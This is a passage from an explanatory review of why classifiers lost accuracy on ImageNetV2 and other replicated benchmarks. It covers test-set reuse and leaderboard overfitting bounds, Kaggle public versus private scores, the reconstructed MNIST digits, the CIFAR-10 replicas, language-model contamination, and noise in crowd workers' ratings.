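For the class "dining table", VisDiff found that ImageNetV2 images show people posing for a picture more often than ImageNet images do. "Birthday party" was also a valid difference, but it separated the two sets less well. Dunlap and colleagues also report that VisDiff detected a shift in time between the two datasets, which fits the decision to search Flickr for photographs taken after the original collection ended.

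These descriptions still need to be checked. On the hardest pairs of image sets in the researchers' own benchmark, where they knew the true difference, VisDiff's first answer was right 61% of the time, and one of its first five was right 80% of the time. Each version of ImageNetV2 has only ten images per class, so a finding about dining tables rests on very few photographs. A difference between two collections also may not be the reason one is harder. To connect posing guests to the drop in accuracy, someone would have to check whether networks miss the table more often when people are sitting around it.

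## Did years of tuning against the old test set cause the drop?

Reuse of the original validation set probably explains little of the drop, although nobody has measured its effect on ImageNet directly. In theory, reusing a test set does almost no harm if researchers choose all their models before seeing any scores, but the damage can be large if they use each score to choose the next model. ImageNet researchers did use their scores, so theory alone can't rule out a large effect. The case against adaptive overfitting therefore depends on how the tested models behaved, and on reasons to think that ordinary research exploits a test set much less than a deliberate attack could.

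### Models chosen in advance

Suppose a researcher fixes $k$ models and then tests all of them on the same $n$ images. For a single model, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits the chance that the test error $L_S$ differs from the population error $L_{\mathcal{D}}$ by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$\Pr\left(|L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}}| > \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

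The chance that this happens to at least one of the $k$ models is no more than the sum of the separate chances, a step known as the union bound. That sum is $2k\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting it equal to $\delta$, the chance of failure one is willing to accept, and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 50,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.6 points for one model, 1.0 point for a thousand and 1.3 points for a million. It grows slowly because $k$ appears only inside a logarithm. The margin would reach 11 points only if $k$ were more than $10^{500}$.

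Even these margins are wider than necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any accuracy, including 50%, where chance variation is largest. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) calculated that a researcher could test 257,397 models with 75.6% accuracy, the average in the ImageNetV2 study, on 50,000 images and still have a 95% chance that every score was within one point of the model's true accuracy. The formula above allows only about 550 models.

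### How feedback breaks the guarantee

These margins no longer hold once a team changes its model because of an earlier score. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes how a team's score in a competition can then keep rising while its model gets no better.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, devised an attack that shows how far this can go. The attacker needs no images and trains no model. The test set has $n$ items, each with a hidden label of 0 or 1, and the attacker sees only scores:

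1. Write down $k$ lists of $n$ random labels.
2. Submit each list and note its score.
3. Keep the lists that were right at least half the time.
4. For each item, take the label that most of the remaining lists give, and submit the result.

Each list is a set of random guesses, but the ones that remain match the hidden labels slightly more often than chance. On 50,000 items, a random list typically scores within about 0.2 points of 50%, and the remaining lists average about 50.18%. The majority vote combines these small advantages, which raises its test score by an amount of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, while its accuracy on new data is still 50%. For 1,000 lists and 50,000 items, that is 0.14, or 14 points, before multiplying by a constant. Under a normal approximation, the constant for this attack is about 0.23, so the gain is about 3.2 points.

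| Models tested ($k$) | Margin if all are fixed in advance | $\sqrt{k/n}$ | Approximate gain from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 points | 4.5 points | 1.0 point |
| 1,000 | 1.0 point | 14 points | 3.2 points |
| 10,000 | 1.1 points | 45 points | 10 points |

About 12,000 submissions would be enough to inflate a score by 11 points in this two-class setting. So adaptive overfitting could, in principle, produce a drop as large as the one on ImageNetV2.

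Blum and Hardt tried the attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The leaderboard rounded scores to five decimal places, as did Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. The final predictions scored much better than chance on those 4,000 labels but were right only about half the time on the other 8,000.

The error from reusing a test set also has a limit. A score on $n$ images can take only $n+1$ values, so, as Mania and colleagues note, an analyst who follows a fixed rule can arrive at no more than $(n+1)^{k-1}$ different models in $k$ rounds. Putting that number into the formula in place of $k$ gives a margin of about 33 points after 1,000 rounds. That margin is too wide to be useful for judging ImageNet scores, so the evidence has to come from how the models performed.

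### The argument from diminishing returns

If adaptive overfitting built up over the years, it should have inflated later networks' scores on the original validation set more than earlier networks'. For example, if it had added five points to PNASNet's score and nothing to AlexNet's, PNASNet's 26.4-point lead on that set would have shrunk to 21.4 points on ImageNetV2, assuming the new images were harder for both networks by the same amount. Instead, the lead grew to 28.2 points.

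Recht and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10. They had expected more overfitting there because the dataset's small size lets many more groups try out designs and settings. The slope was 1.69 (95% interval 1.63 to 1.76). The best network lost 2.9 points on their new images, while the oldest method lost 12.5.

The argument depends on what a change in the images would do by itself. If harder photographs widen the gaps between models, they could hide some overfitting that grew over time. In the example above, they would have to widen a real lead of 21.4 points to 28.2. The slope is also in doubt, since *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* puts it close to 1 after correcting for noise in the crowd ratings. A slope of 1 would still mean no diminishing returns, but it would leave the argument less room for error.

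As Recht and colleagues acknowledge, an equal inflation of every model's score would escape this test, because it would lower the line without changing its slope. A large inflation of that kind is hard to explain, though. It could arise if every team tuned its own model about equally hard and passed on none of the benefit. But a team that picks the best of a thousand variants fixed in advance gains at most about one point. The Fisher vector models are also awkward for this explanation. They belong to a line of research that neural networks displaced after 2012, so they can have had little of the later tuning, yet the largest one lost 11.0 points. (Its accuracy was so low to begin with that the comparison with neural networks is a loose one.)

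### The Ladder

Moritz Hardt, one of the inventors of the attack, writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) that the statistical rule was to lock test sets in a vault, that machine learning researchers did the opposite, and that benchmarks worked anyway. He calls this "more of a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson".

One possible reason comes from the paper that introduced the attack, in which Blum and Hardt proposed a way to run a leaderboard called the Ladder. If a new submission's error is lower than the best so far by more than a set margin $\eta$, the leaderboard publishes the new error, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the old best score.

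This defeats the attack because almost every random list now gets the same reply, and the attacker can't tell which ones were slightly lucky. More generally, the best score can improve only about $1/\eta$ times, so there are far fewer possible histories of replies, and far fewer models an analyst can reach by reacting to them. Applying the union bound to that smaller number, Blum and Hardt prove that the error of the published best score is at most of order

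$$\left(\frac{\ln(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

With 50,000 images, and ignoring constant factors, the guarantee limits inflation to about 7 points for a thousand submissions and 8 for a million. The number of submissions hardly matters, but the guarantee is too loose to rule out inflation of several points.

In their experiments, Blum and Hardt used a version that automatically sets the margin to one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. Its scores were only slightly biased under the attack on 4,000 labels. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, and only a few places among the top ten changed.

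ImageNet's validation set had no such protection, but Blum and Hardt remark that researchers may behave as if it did. Someone who uses the test set only to check whether a new model scores well above the previous best is effectively following the Ladder's rule. Recht and colleagues offer this as one possible reason they saw no diminishing returns.

It is difficult to check whether tuning caused the drop. Many researchers saw every score, not just the records, and nothing stopped them from acting on a difference of 0.1 points. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, a 2015 analysis of the Ladder, found that when participants hold several accounts, the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Laboratories that each tune against their own best score and then read each other's papers may be in a similar position.

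*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) borrows from methods that protect privacy in data analysis. Analysts can query the test data many times, but noise added to the answers keeps them from learning too much about individual items. This reduces the worst-case bias from about $\sqrt{k/n}$ to about $k^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$. For 1,000 queries on 50,000 images, the bias falls from 14 points to 2.5, again ignoring constant factors. Google Research also mentions preregistration, in which researchers commit to an experiment before they see the data. Neither safeguard can explain why ImageNet lasted so long as a benchmark, because anyone could download the validation labels and compute exact scores.

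### The narrow range of models

The attack chooses its answer to each test item directly, but a researcher who tunes a network has much less control. The network learns from a fixed set of training images by one of a few similar methods, and the researcher discards it if it does badly on those images. The validation labels can influence it only through choices such as the number of layers or the learning rate. Recht and colleagues suggest that this workflow may be able to produce few enough different models for the ordinary margins of error to hold.

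If validation scores settled $B$ yes-or-no choices, tuning could have produced at most $2^B$ models. As a rough estimate, applying the formula for models fixed in advance to all of them gives a margin of 2.7 points for a hundred choices. Inflating accuracy by 11 points would take more than 1,700 choices.

A network built in 2018 inherited many choices that earlier researchers had tuned on the same images, so the relevant number of settings is larger than the number in any one paper. But a score reaches the edge of the margin only if researchers happen on one of the luckiest combinations, and nobody can train $2^{100}$ networks to look for one.

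### Similarity between models

Mania and colleagues tested a related idea, that the models people try are much alike. They took 66 classifiers from the ImageNetV2 study and counted, for each of the 2,145 pairs, the share of original validation images on which the two were both right or both wrong. If two models with 75.6% accuracy made their mistakes independently, this share would be

$$0.756^2 + 0.244^2 \approx 63\%$$

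If the 66 models had made mistakes independently, two models would have been either both right or both wrong on 62% of the images, on average. The measured average was 85%. All the models were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%, so almost a third of the test set did not distinguish any of the models.

Two models' scores can differ only because of images that one gets right and the other gets wrong. The fewer such images there are, the less the scores tend to differ by chance. In the first section's example, the best of twenty equally good versions scored about 0.36 points too high. If the versions agree on 85% of images, that falls to about 0.23 points.

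Similarity between models also improves the union bound, which adds up the models' chances of a misleading score as if no two of them could be misled at once. Similar models tend to be misled together, so the sum counts the same errors more than once. Mania and colleagues group the models around a smaller number of representatives, and that number largely replaces $k$ in the bound. Their general theorem is too loose to be useful at ImageNet's size, so they calculated the probabilities numerically. With 85% agreement between models, the number of models a researcher can safely test rises about fourfold, to roughly a million.

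Mania and colleagues get a safe number of $10^8$ by making the stronger assumption that each image is either easy for every model or one on which the models err independently. Because real models also share mistakes on the hard images, the researchers think the safe number is probably larger still.

Networks from a single round of tuning are even more alike. On CIFAR-10, the team ran DARTS, a program that searches for good network designs, using earlier results to guide the search. Twenty randomly chosen designs from the search had an average accuracy of 96.8% and agreed on 97.5% of the images. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have agreed on about 94%. Because of this similarity, about 10 times as many designs could be safely tested according to the numerical method, and about 16,000 times as many under the stronger assumption. The team also trained 320 versions of a ResNet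 with randomly chosen settings, which were also much more similar than expected by chance.

These counts are for models fixed in advance, which limits what we can conclude from them about ImageNet. When researchers choose models based on earlier test scores, every possible sequence of scores can lead to a different model. Mania and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting tree can easily contain $10^8$ models. In the worst case, it passes that size by the third round, because 50,001 possible scores in each of the first two rounds make 2.5 billion combinations. Mania and colleagues prove that similarity also protects against overfitting through this feedback if a small enough set of representative models covers the whole tree, but they do not show that ImageNet research meets this condition. They also leave open why the models are so similar.

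### The protection from many classes

In the two-class attack, learning that a guess is wrong reveals the right answer. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a random guess is almost always wrong, and finding that out rules out only one label.

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, worked out how much this helps. For an attacker with no prior knowledge of the labels, $m$ classes and a moderate number of queries, they prove that the bias is at most about

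$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{nm}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The number of queries needed to reach a given bias therefore grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. They also generalised the majority-vote attack to many classes, giving more weight to the lists that scored better. Its gain is of order $\sqrt{k/n}/m$, which is smaller than the upper bound. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) took up the question this left open, and its authors report that they determined how much overfitting is possible for any number of classes, queries and images.

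Researchers don't guess ImageNet labels at random, however. A good network already classifies most images correctly and usually has only a few plausible labels for each of the rest. Feldman and colleagues therefore suggest treating $n$ as the number of hard-to-classify images and $m$ as the number of plausible labels for each.

The experiment used the 50,000 original validation images and a ResNet-50 with 75.1% top-1 accuracy. The attacker knew the network's score for every class on every image but not the labels, and could submit 5,200 sets of predictions. The table shows how much the attack inflated accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

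| How the attacker used the network | Gain in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Took its class probabilities as a starting point | 0.42 points |
| Attacked only the 10,000 images it was least sure about | 1.44 points |
| Attacked those images and chose only between its top two guesses | 3.0 points |

By the rough calculation used earlier, 5,200 submissions on 50,000 two-class items would gain about 7 points. The attack became stronger with fewer plausible labels, as the theory predicts, but even the best version gained well under 7 points.

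These experiments are the best available guide to how large the adaptivity gap on ImageNet could be. The average drop on ImageNetV2 was 11.8 points, and a deliberate attack with thousands of queries produced about a quarter of that. Even with unlimited queries, the strongest version could not have gained more than 10.2 points, which is less than the whole drop, because the right label was among the network's top two guesses for only 85.3% of images.

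The comparison isn't exact, because the field may have run many more than 5,200 evaluations over seven years, and nobody kept count. But researchers who tune networks don't combine thousands of lists of guesses into one, and Feldman and colleagues think a well-intentioned researcher is unlikely to carry out such an attack by accident.

### What is still missing

Mania and colleagues expect the full explanation to combine several of these effects. The effect they found is compatible with the effect of having many classes, since both reduce what an analyst can learn from a score.

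*train test split* (2025), a blog post about a simulation of benchmark testing, predicts that real benchmarks overstate performance by much more than the simulation did, because researchers get stuck on one line of designs, explore unsystematically and do not publish negative results. The post also reports Benjamin Recht's distinction between adaptive overfitting and what he calls contextual overfitting, where new data differ from the old. The losses on ImageNetV2 look mostly contextual in his terms.

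ImageNet has no untouched second test set, but Kaggle competitions do, because their final rankings use data that the teams never received scores for. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than one hundred of these competitions and reports little evidence of substantial overfitting.

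## What happened when other heavily used benchmarks were tested on fresh data?

Scores fell on most of the benchmarks that researchers tested on fresh data, but how far they fell depended largely on where the data came from. When the data had been held back from the original collection, scores usually changed by about a point or less. When someone collected new data, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet, the drop ranged from near zero to more than 15 points. In both cases, the models' ranking mostly stayed the same.

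Data held back at random are better for measuring the effect of reuse. If the old and fresh test sets are random parts of one collection, there is no distribution gap between them, so any difference in a model's scores comes from chance or from tuning on the old test set. Because this works for a single model, it would also reveal an inflation that was the same for every model, which the comparison of old and new ImageNet scores could not.

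### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Every Kaggle competition with a random split allows a comparison between reused and fresh test data. Kaggle divides the test items into a public and a private part and releases them together without labels, so contestants should not know which items are in which part. Contestants submit predictions for all the items but see only their public score until the deadline. The private score then decides the winners.

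In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. These are the four with the most submissions:

| Competition | Submissions | Public items | Private items | Top 10% of submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
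| Predicting voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | 249,343 | Public and private scores nearly equal |
| Allstate purchase prediction | 24,532 | 59,657 | 139,199 | Public scores about a point too high |
| TensorFlow speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 155,365 | Private scores about a point higher |
| Cdiscount image classification | 5,859 | 530,455 | 1,237,727 | Public and private scores nearly equal |

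Across all submissions, public and private scores rose together in 33 of the 34 competitions. The exception was a contest on recognising floor surfaces from a robot's sensors, and its organisers confirmed that the public and private test data were not a simple random split.

The top 10% of submissions by public score are the most likely to have been tuned to the public items. In the Allstate contest, their public scores were about a point too high, as adaptive overfitting would predict. In the speech contest, which had the fewest public items, their public scores were too low, so any tuning did not visibly inflate them.

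The researchers also checked whether the gaps were larger than chance would produce. Given each submission's total number of mistakes, they calculated how often a random split of the test items would produce a gap between public and private scores at least as large as the observed one. Large gaps were more common than chance predicts in most of the four competitions. They were most common among the top 10% of submissions and least common among teams' first submissions, which were made before any feedback. Adaptive overfitting would produce the same order.

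This test is very strict, though. It treats every submission as if it had its own random split, but all of them share one. Many contestants also use the same software and so make similar mistakes. With nearly 200,000 test items, as in the Allstate contest, even a tiny difference is statistically significant. The best submissions may have overfit somewhat, but by about a point at most.

Five of the 34 competitions had noticeably larger average gaps. One was the robot contest. The others had very small test sets, or test sets that were small in effect:

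- One had a public part of only 90 items.
- Two had private parts of 100 and 209 items.
- One had about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from only seven people.

Roelofs and colleagues suggest that about 10,000 items is a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting. The other 86 competitions, which used different scoring rules, looked similar, although the available data did not allow error bars for them.

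The Kaggle results are strong evidence that ordinary model-building rarely inflates scores by much. Contestants came from many backgrounds and used many kinds of model, whereas most models in the ImageNetV2 study were convolutional networks. But the comparison with ImageNet is imperfect, because a Kaggle contest ends at its deadline and contestants never see the test labels, while researchers had the ImageNet validation labels for about seven years.

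### Rankings on private data

Roelofs and colleagues did not study changes in rank, because near-ties make them hard to interpret. If hundreds of teams have almost the same public score, small random differences on the private items can move a team many places without any overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues compared their results with another analyst's study of rank changes, and the two mostly agreed about which competitions had problems.

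Later work on Kaggle supports both findings. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a history of Kaggle's first 15 years, found that public and private scores generally move in parallel over time, though with considerable variance. *MLE-bench* (2024), which scores AI agents on past Kaggle competitions, uses private leaderboards because it found that submissions sometimes overfit the public ones, though it does not report by how much.

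Blum and Hardt tested their Ladder on a photo-quality contest, where the 50 best submissions did slightly worse on the public items than on the private ones. They attributed this to chance differences in how many hard photographs fell into each part. They also chose the 50 by private score, which favours submissions that were lucky on the private items.

*MS MARCO* (2021) describes a similar check on a leaderboard for text search, where systems rank documents by relevance. Every participant also ran 45 extra queries, and the organisers kept those scores private. They then resampled the queries 1,000 times to see how stable the ranking was. The system in first place on the public queries came third or fourth on average on the private ones, depending on the measure. That could be mild overfitting, but 45 queries, compared with 5,793 on the public leaderboard, are too few to separate close competitors.

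### The lost MNIST digits

MNIST is a set of small images of handwritten digits, made in 1994, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. By 2019, hundreds of papers had reported results on the same test images.

MNIST's creators had prepared 60,000 test images. The American standards agency NIST had published two sets of handwritten digits, one by Census Bureau employees and a harder one by high school students. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, describes how MNIST's creators reshuffled them because the original training and test data came from different populations. They then cut the test set to 10,000 images, possibly because the computers of the time were slow. The other 50,000 were never distributed, so nobody could have tuned a model on them.

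Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, recovered the lost MNIST test images by reconstructing the original processing steps. The published description specified which NIST digits to use, but was vague about how to crop, resize and centre them. They wrote a first version of the code and paired each image it produced with the most similar image in the MNIST training set. They studied the worst matches to find errors in the code, corrected them and repeated the process. They used only training images for this, so the test images did not influence the reconstruction.

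The reconstructions were nearly exact. In the typical image, no pixel differed from the original by more than one step on a scale of 0 to 255. A version of LeNet-5, a convolutional network from the 1990s, misclassified 0.82% of the official test images and 0.81% of their reconstructions. Any larger change in error on the lost digits therefore has a cause other than the reconstruction.

Every model did slightly worse on the lost digits. The table gives error rates for models trained on the official training set. The two models whose names begin with TFKR came from a public collection of MNIST programs.

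| Model | Official 10,000 | Lost 50,000 | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFKR-a, three networks combined | 0.24% | 0.32% | 0.08 |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% | 0.16 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% | 0.10 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% | 0.26 |
| TFKR-b, a single network | 0.86% | 0.97% | 0.11 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% | 0.33 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% | 0.41 |
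| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% | 0.24 |

Each increase is between about one and three standard errors, so several of them could be chance. All the models got worse, but they were tested on the same digits, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent tests. The loss is tiny in absolute terms compared with the 11.8 points on ImageNetV2, but it is larger relative to the models' low error rates. VGG-11's error rate rose by more than 40%. It is unclear whether the absolute or the relative change is the better guide to ImageNet, where error rates are far higher.

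Only two pairs of models in the table swap places, VGG-11 with ResNet-18 and LeNet-5 with TFKR-b, and the models in each pair were within 0.04 points of each other on the official test set. The best number of neighbours and the best settings for the support vector machine were the same on the official and lost images. For the network with one hidden layer, 700 hidden units were best on the official images and 1,100 on the lost ones, but networks with 300 to 1,100 units did about equally well on both.

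The official 10,000 were not quite a random sample of the full 60,000, however. According to the reconstruction, 5,001 seem to be a random selection of the students' digits, but the other 4,999 are consecutive images from 48 Census Bureau employees. The lost digits include the work of other employees, and differences in how clearly they wrote could raise the error rate without any overfitting or hide some overfitting. Yadav and Bottou point out that the employees' digits are very clean and contribute little to the total error. Still, LeNet-5's whole increase could be explained if its error rate on employees' digits were about half a point higher in the lost set than in the official one.

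### Why the order can outlast the scores

Yadav and Bottou say the ranking is stable because all the models are tested on the same images. In their example, classifier A gets 200 of 10,000 digits wrong and classifier B gets 170 wrong. Taken separately, the error rates are 2.0% and 1.7%, each with a margin of about 0.3 points, so it is unclear whether B is better.

But the two classifiers miss 160 digits in common. A alone misses another 40, and B alone misses another 10. If the classifiers were equally good, those 50 digits should split about evenly, and a split of 40 to 10 would be extremely unlikely. We could still conclude with 95% confidence that B is better if this were one of 4,545 such comparisons. Repeated testing weakens the absolute scores much more. After only 50 experiments, the margin of error on A's error rate grows to about half a percentage point, too wide to tell the classifiers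 apart.

These figures assume that researchers choose all the comparisons before seeing any result, which is not how people used MNIST. The calculation still shows why a benchmark can keep ranking models correctly after its scores become too optimistic.

### CIFAR-10.1, a new collection

CIFAR-10 has no unused images of this kind, so Recht and colleagues collected more. The dataset, published in 2009, has 60,000 tiny colour images, including 10,000 in the test set, sorted into ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Its creators took the images from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures gathered by typing about 75,000 nouns into search engines. They paid students to pick out the ones that fitted each class.

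CIFAR-10's procedure was easier to repeat than ImageNet's because each CIFAR-10 image has an exact copy in Tiny Images, so Recht and colleagues could look up the search term behind it. The most common term in the airplane class is "stealth bomber", so a new set full of passenger jets would have been a different test. The team took the 25 most common terms for each class, which cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10, and matched their proportions in the new set.

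To build CIFAR-10.1, two of the researchers took on the original roles. One picked about 9,000 candidate images, following the instructions given to the students, and the other rejected unclear or unsuitable ones. They then selected about 2,000 of the remaining images, with the same precautions as for ImageNetV2 against near copies, a shortage of good pictures and early looks at model scores.

They tested 34 models, with these results for seven of them:

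| Model | Rank | Original test set | CIFAR-10.1 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 1 → 1 | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 6 → 5 | 97.1 | 93.0 | 4.1 |
| Wide ResNet | 16 → 14 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 |
| ResNet-110 | 23 → 24 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 |
| VGG-15 | 27 → 27 | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 |
| CudaConvNet | 30 → 30 | 88.5 | 77.5 | 11.0 |
| Random features | 31 → 31 | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |

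Over all the models, the loss ran from 3 to 15 points. The fitted line is

$$\text{new} = 1.69 \times \text{old} - 72.7$$

An earlier version of the study, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018), reported similar results for 30 models, with a slope of 1.62 and accuracy drops of 4 to 10 points.

Even small improvements carried over to the new test set. Cutout is a training method that blanks out a random square in each image. Adding it to one Shake-Shake network raised its accuracy by only 0.12 points on the old test set, less than the margin of error, but by about 1.5 points on the new one. Someone who saw only the old scores could easily have dismissed the gain as a result of tuning to the test set.

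### Looking for the missing CIFAR-10 points

CIFAR-10 networks take little compute to train, so Recht and colleagues could check more possible causes of the accuracy drop than they could on ImageNet. Chance does not explain the drop, because the margin of error on the new test set is only about 1.2 points.

Another candidate was near copies. The team found that about 800 of the 10,000 original test images had a near copy in the training set, and most classifiers got 99% to 100% of these right. A classifier with 93% accuracy overall must then have an accuracy $a$ on the remaining images that satisfies

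$$0.93 = 0.92\,a + 0.08 \times 1.00$$

This gives $a \approx 92.4\%$, so near copies raise the network's score by about 0.6 points, whereas such networks lost 8 or 9 points. Barz and Denzler found fewer copies in CIFAR-10, where 3.3% of test images had duplicates in the training set. By the same arithmetic, that share would raise a score of 93% by only about 0.2 points. They also found duplicates for 10% of test images in CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, and replaced the duplicates in both datasets to make cleaner versions called ciFAIR.

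The drop could also have come from settings tuned to the old images. The researchers tried 175 combinations of learning rate and two other settings for a VGG network, but the best raised its accuracy on the new set only from 85.3% to 85.8%. Cross-validation on the original data did not predict the drop. When the researchers retrained three networks on different divisions of that data, the held-out scores stayed within about a point of the original test scores.

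Three checks dealt with differences between the old and new images:

- The team added half of the new images to the training data and tested on the other half. The VGG network scored 85.1% and 85.4% in two runs, against 84.9% without the extra images.
- They trained networks to tell old test images from new ones. The best was right 53.1% of the time, which is within the margin of error of guessing.
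- The new set had too few ships, 8% instead of 10%. Correcting this raised the weaker models by about 0.3 points and did nothing for the best one.

These checks would have caught a large difference but are less good at finding a subtle one. About 1,000 extra images are few next to 50,000 training images, and a network trained on 3,200 images may not learn to spot small differences in how two people choose pictures. Recht and colleagues also looked at the new images that no model got right and found them all valid and recognisable. In a small experiment, people did no worse on the hardest new images than on the hardest old ones. The researchers were left with the same conjecture as for ImageNet, that small variations in the human labelling explain the drop.

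### A second CIFAR-10 replica

In *Harder or Different?*, Lu and colleagues (2020) used different annotators to build a second replica of CIFAR-10, called CIFAR-10.2. Like the original and the earlier replica, CIFAR-10.1, it draws its images from Tiny Images. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), a study of how models' scores on different datasets are related, therefore describes the replicas as differing from the original in how people filtered the images. Models lost accuracy on both replicas, which makes it less likely that a quirk in one team's choices explains the drop.

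The second replica, CIFAR-10.2, may have its own faults. *Deephys* (2023), which presents a tool for diagnosing why networks fail on new data, reports accuracy about 10 points lower on CIFAR-10.2 than on CIFAR-10. The units inside the network responded to almost identical features in both sets, such as those of dogs or planes. Among the images that the network confused, the researchers found many more wrong labels and difficult pictures in CIFAR-10.2. Wrong labels would lower every model's score for reasons unrelated to how well it recognises objects. However, the paper shows examples from only a few classes, and the same explanation may not apply to CIFAR-10.1.

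*Re-Assessing Accuracy Degradation* also gives reason to doubt that weak models are the main cause of the losses. It uses the models' uncertainty estimates to separate the effect of a changed test set from that of a model's failure to generalise. The results for 564 trained networks, on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and their replicas, went against the usual assumption that the models were inadequate. However, the method assumes that the models' confidence is informative.

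### Question answering and ImageNot

Scores do not always fall on a newly collected test set. In the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), a model reads a Wikipedia paragraph and marks the words that answer a question. Miller, Krauth and colleagues built four new test sets for SQuAD in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020). Scores changed little on new Wikipedia paragraphs, and they found no evidence of adaptive overfitting after several years of heavy use.

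The other three sets used the same kind of question with different text. Average scores, which measure the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, fell by 3.8 points on *New York Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. Nobody had tuned models on any of these texts, so differences in the text account for the range from 3.8 to 17.4. The Wikipedia result is weaker evidence than a random split would be, because slightly easier new questions could hide a small adaptivity gap, though the two effects would have to cancel almost exactly by coincidence.

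Network designs retrained on ImageNot (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) kept their ImageNet order. This supports ImageNet's ranking of the designs but doesn't show how much their ImageNet scores were inflated.

### Contamination in language models

With language models, contamination became a more important problem than tuning, because a model's training text may contain the test questions and their answers. Like adaptive overfitting, contamination makes old scores too high. But adaptive overfitting gives the model information about the test set only through the choices researchers make after seeing scores. Contamination lets the model learn from the test items directly, even if nobody has looked at a score.

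Suppose a model gets a share $a$ of unseen questions right, and has memorised the answers to a share $c$ of the test. Its score is then

$$a + c\,(1 - a)$$

A model with a true accuracy of 60% that has memorised a tenth of the test questions scores 64%. That four-point gain is larger than the three points that Feldman and colleagues' strongest attack on ImageNet gained from 5,200 submissions. The limits on adaptive overfitting don't cover memorisation, since they depend on the number of models researchers could choose and take the training data as given. The duplicates in CIFAR-10 are a mild case of this problem because classifiers already got most of the other images right.

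Contamination can also change a ranking more easily. The ImageNet models in the 2019 study were all trained on much the same images, whereas companies train language models on different text, which may contain different parts of a benchmark.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, tested models on fresh data for GSM8k, a widely used set of school arithmetic word problems. They commissioned a new set, GSM1k, about the same size as GSM8k's test portion, and checked that the two were alike in several ways, including how often people solved the problems and how many steps the solutions took. Because GSM1k was newly collected, like ImageNetV2, it could still differ from the original in difficulty.

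Some models lost up to 8 points on GSM1k, and in several model families almost every size did worse, but many of the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. A difference in difficulty should have affected models of similar ability about equally, so the uneven losses suggest a cause in the models or their training. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k questions tended to lose more, as expected if they had seen those questions before. The relationship was only moderate, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36, so memorisation probably explains only part of the loss.

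Another approach is to test models on questions written after they were trained. In *MathArena*, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics contests soon after the organisers published the problems. They found strong signs of contamination in scores on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high school contest whose problems had been on the web for some time. The best models still did well on harder contests held after the models' release, so their ability did not come mainly from memorised answers. Contests vary in difficulty from year to year, so a lower score on a newer one does not by itself prove that a model had seen the older one.

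## Did noise in the crowd workers' ratings make the new images harder?

Noise in the workers' ratings probably made ImageNetV2 harder than the original test set, though no one intended this. Recht and colleagues chose images that workers had ticked as matching their label about as often as the original validation images, but only about ten workers rated each one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that matching on such noisy ratings lets in too many images that fit their labels less well, even though the noise itself is unbiased. By their best estimate, this accounts for about 8 of the 11.7 percentage points of accuracy that models lost on average.

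### Why equal ratings can hide unequal images

Every image has a true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would tick it for its class. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of this number. If 75% of all workers would tick an image, between six and nine out of ten randomly chosen workers will tick it about 87% of the time.

These errors cancel out over many images, but they cause a problem when someone infers an image's true selection frequency from its reading. Engstrom and colleagues imagine one photograph from the original validation set and one from the Flickr pool, both with a reading of 0.75. ImageNet's organisers had already filtered the validation images, so most of them are clear, and this one's true selection frequency is probably above 0.75. Most Flickr candidates are poor, so the Flickr photograph's true selection frequency is probably below 0.75.

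Suppose, for example, that half of all workers would tick a "weak" image and 90% would tick a "clear" one. The weak image then has a 4.4% chance of getting exactly eight ticks out of ten, and the clear one has a 19.4% chance.

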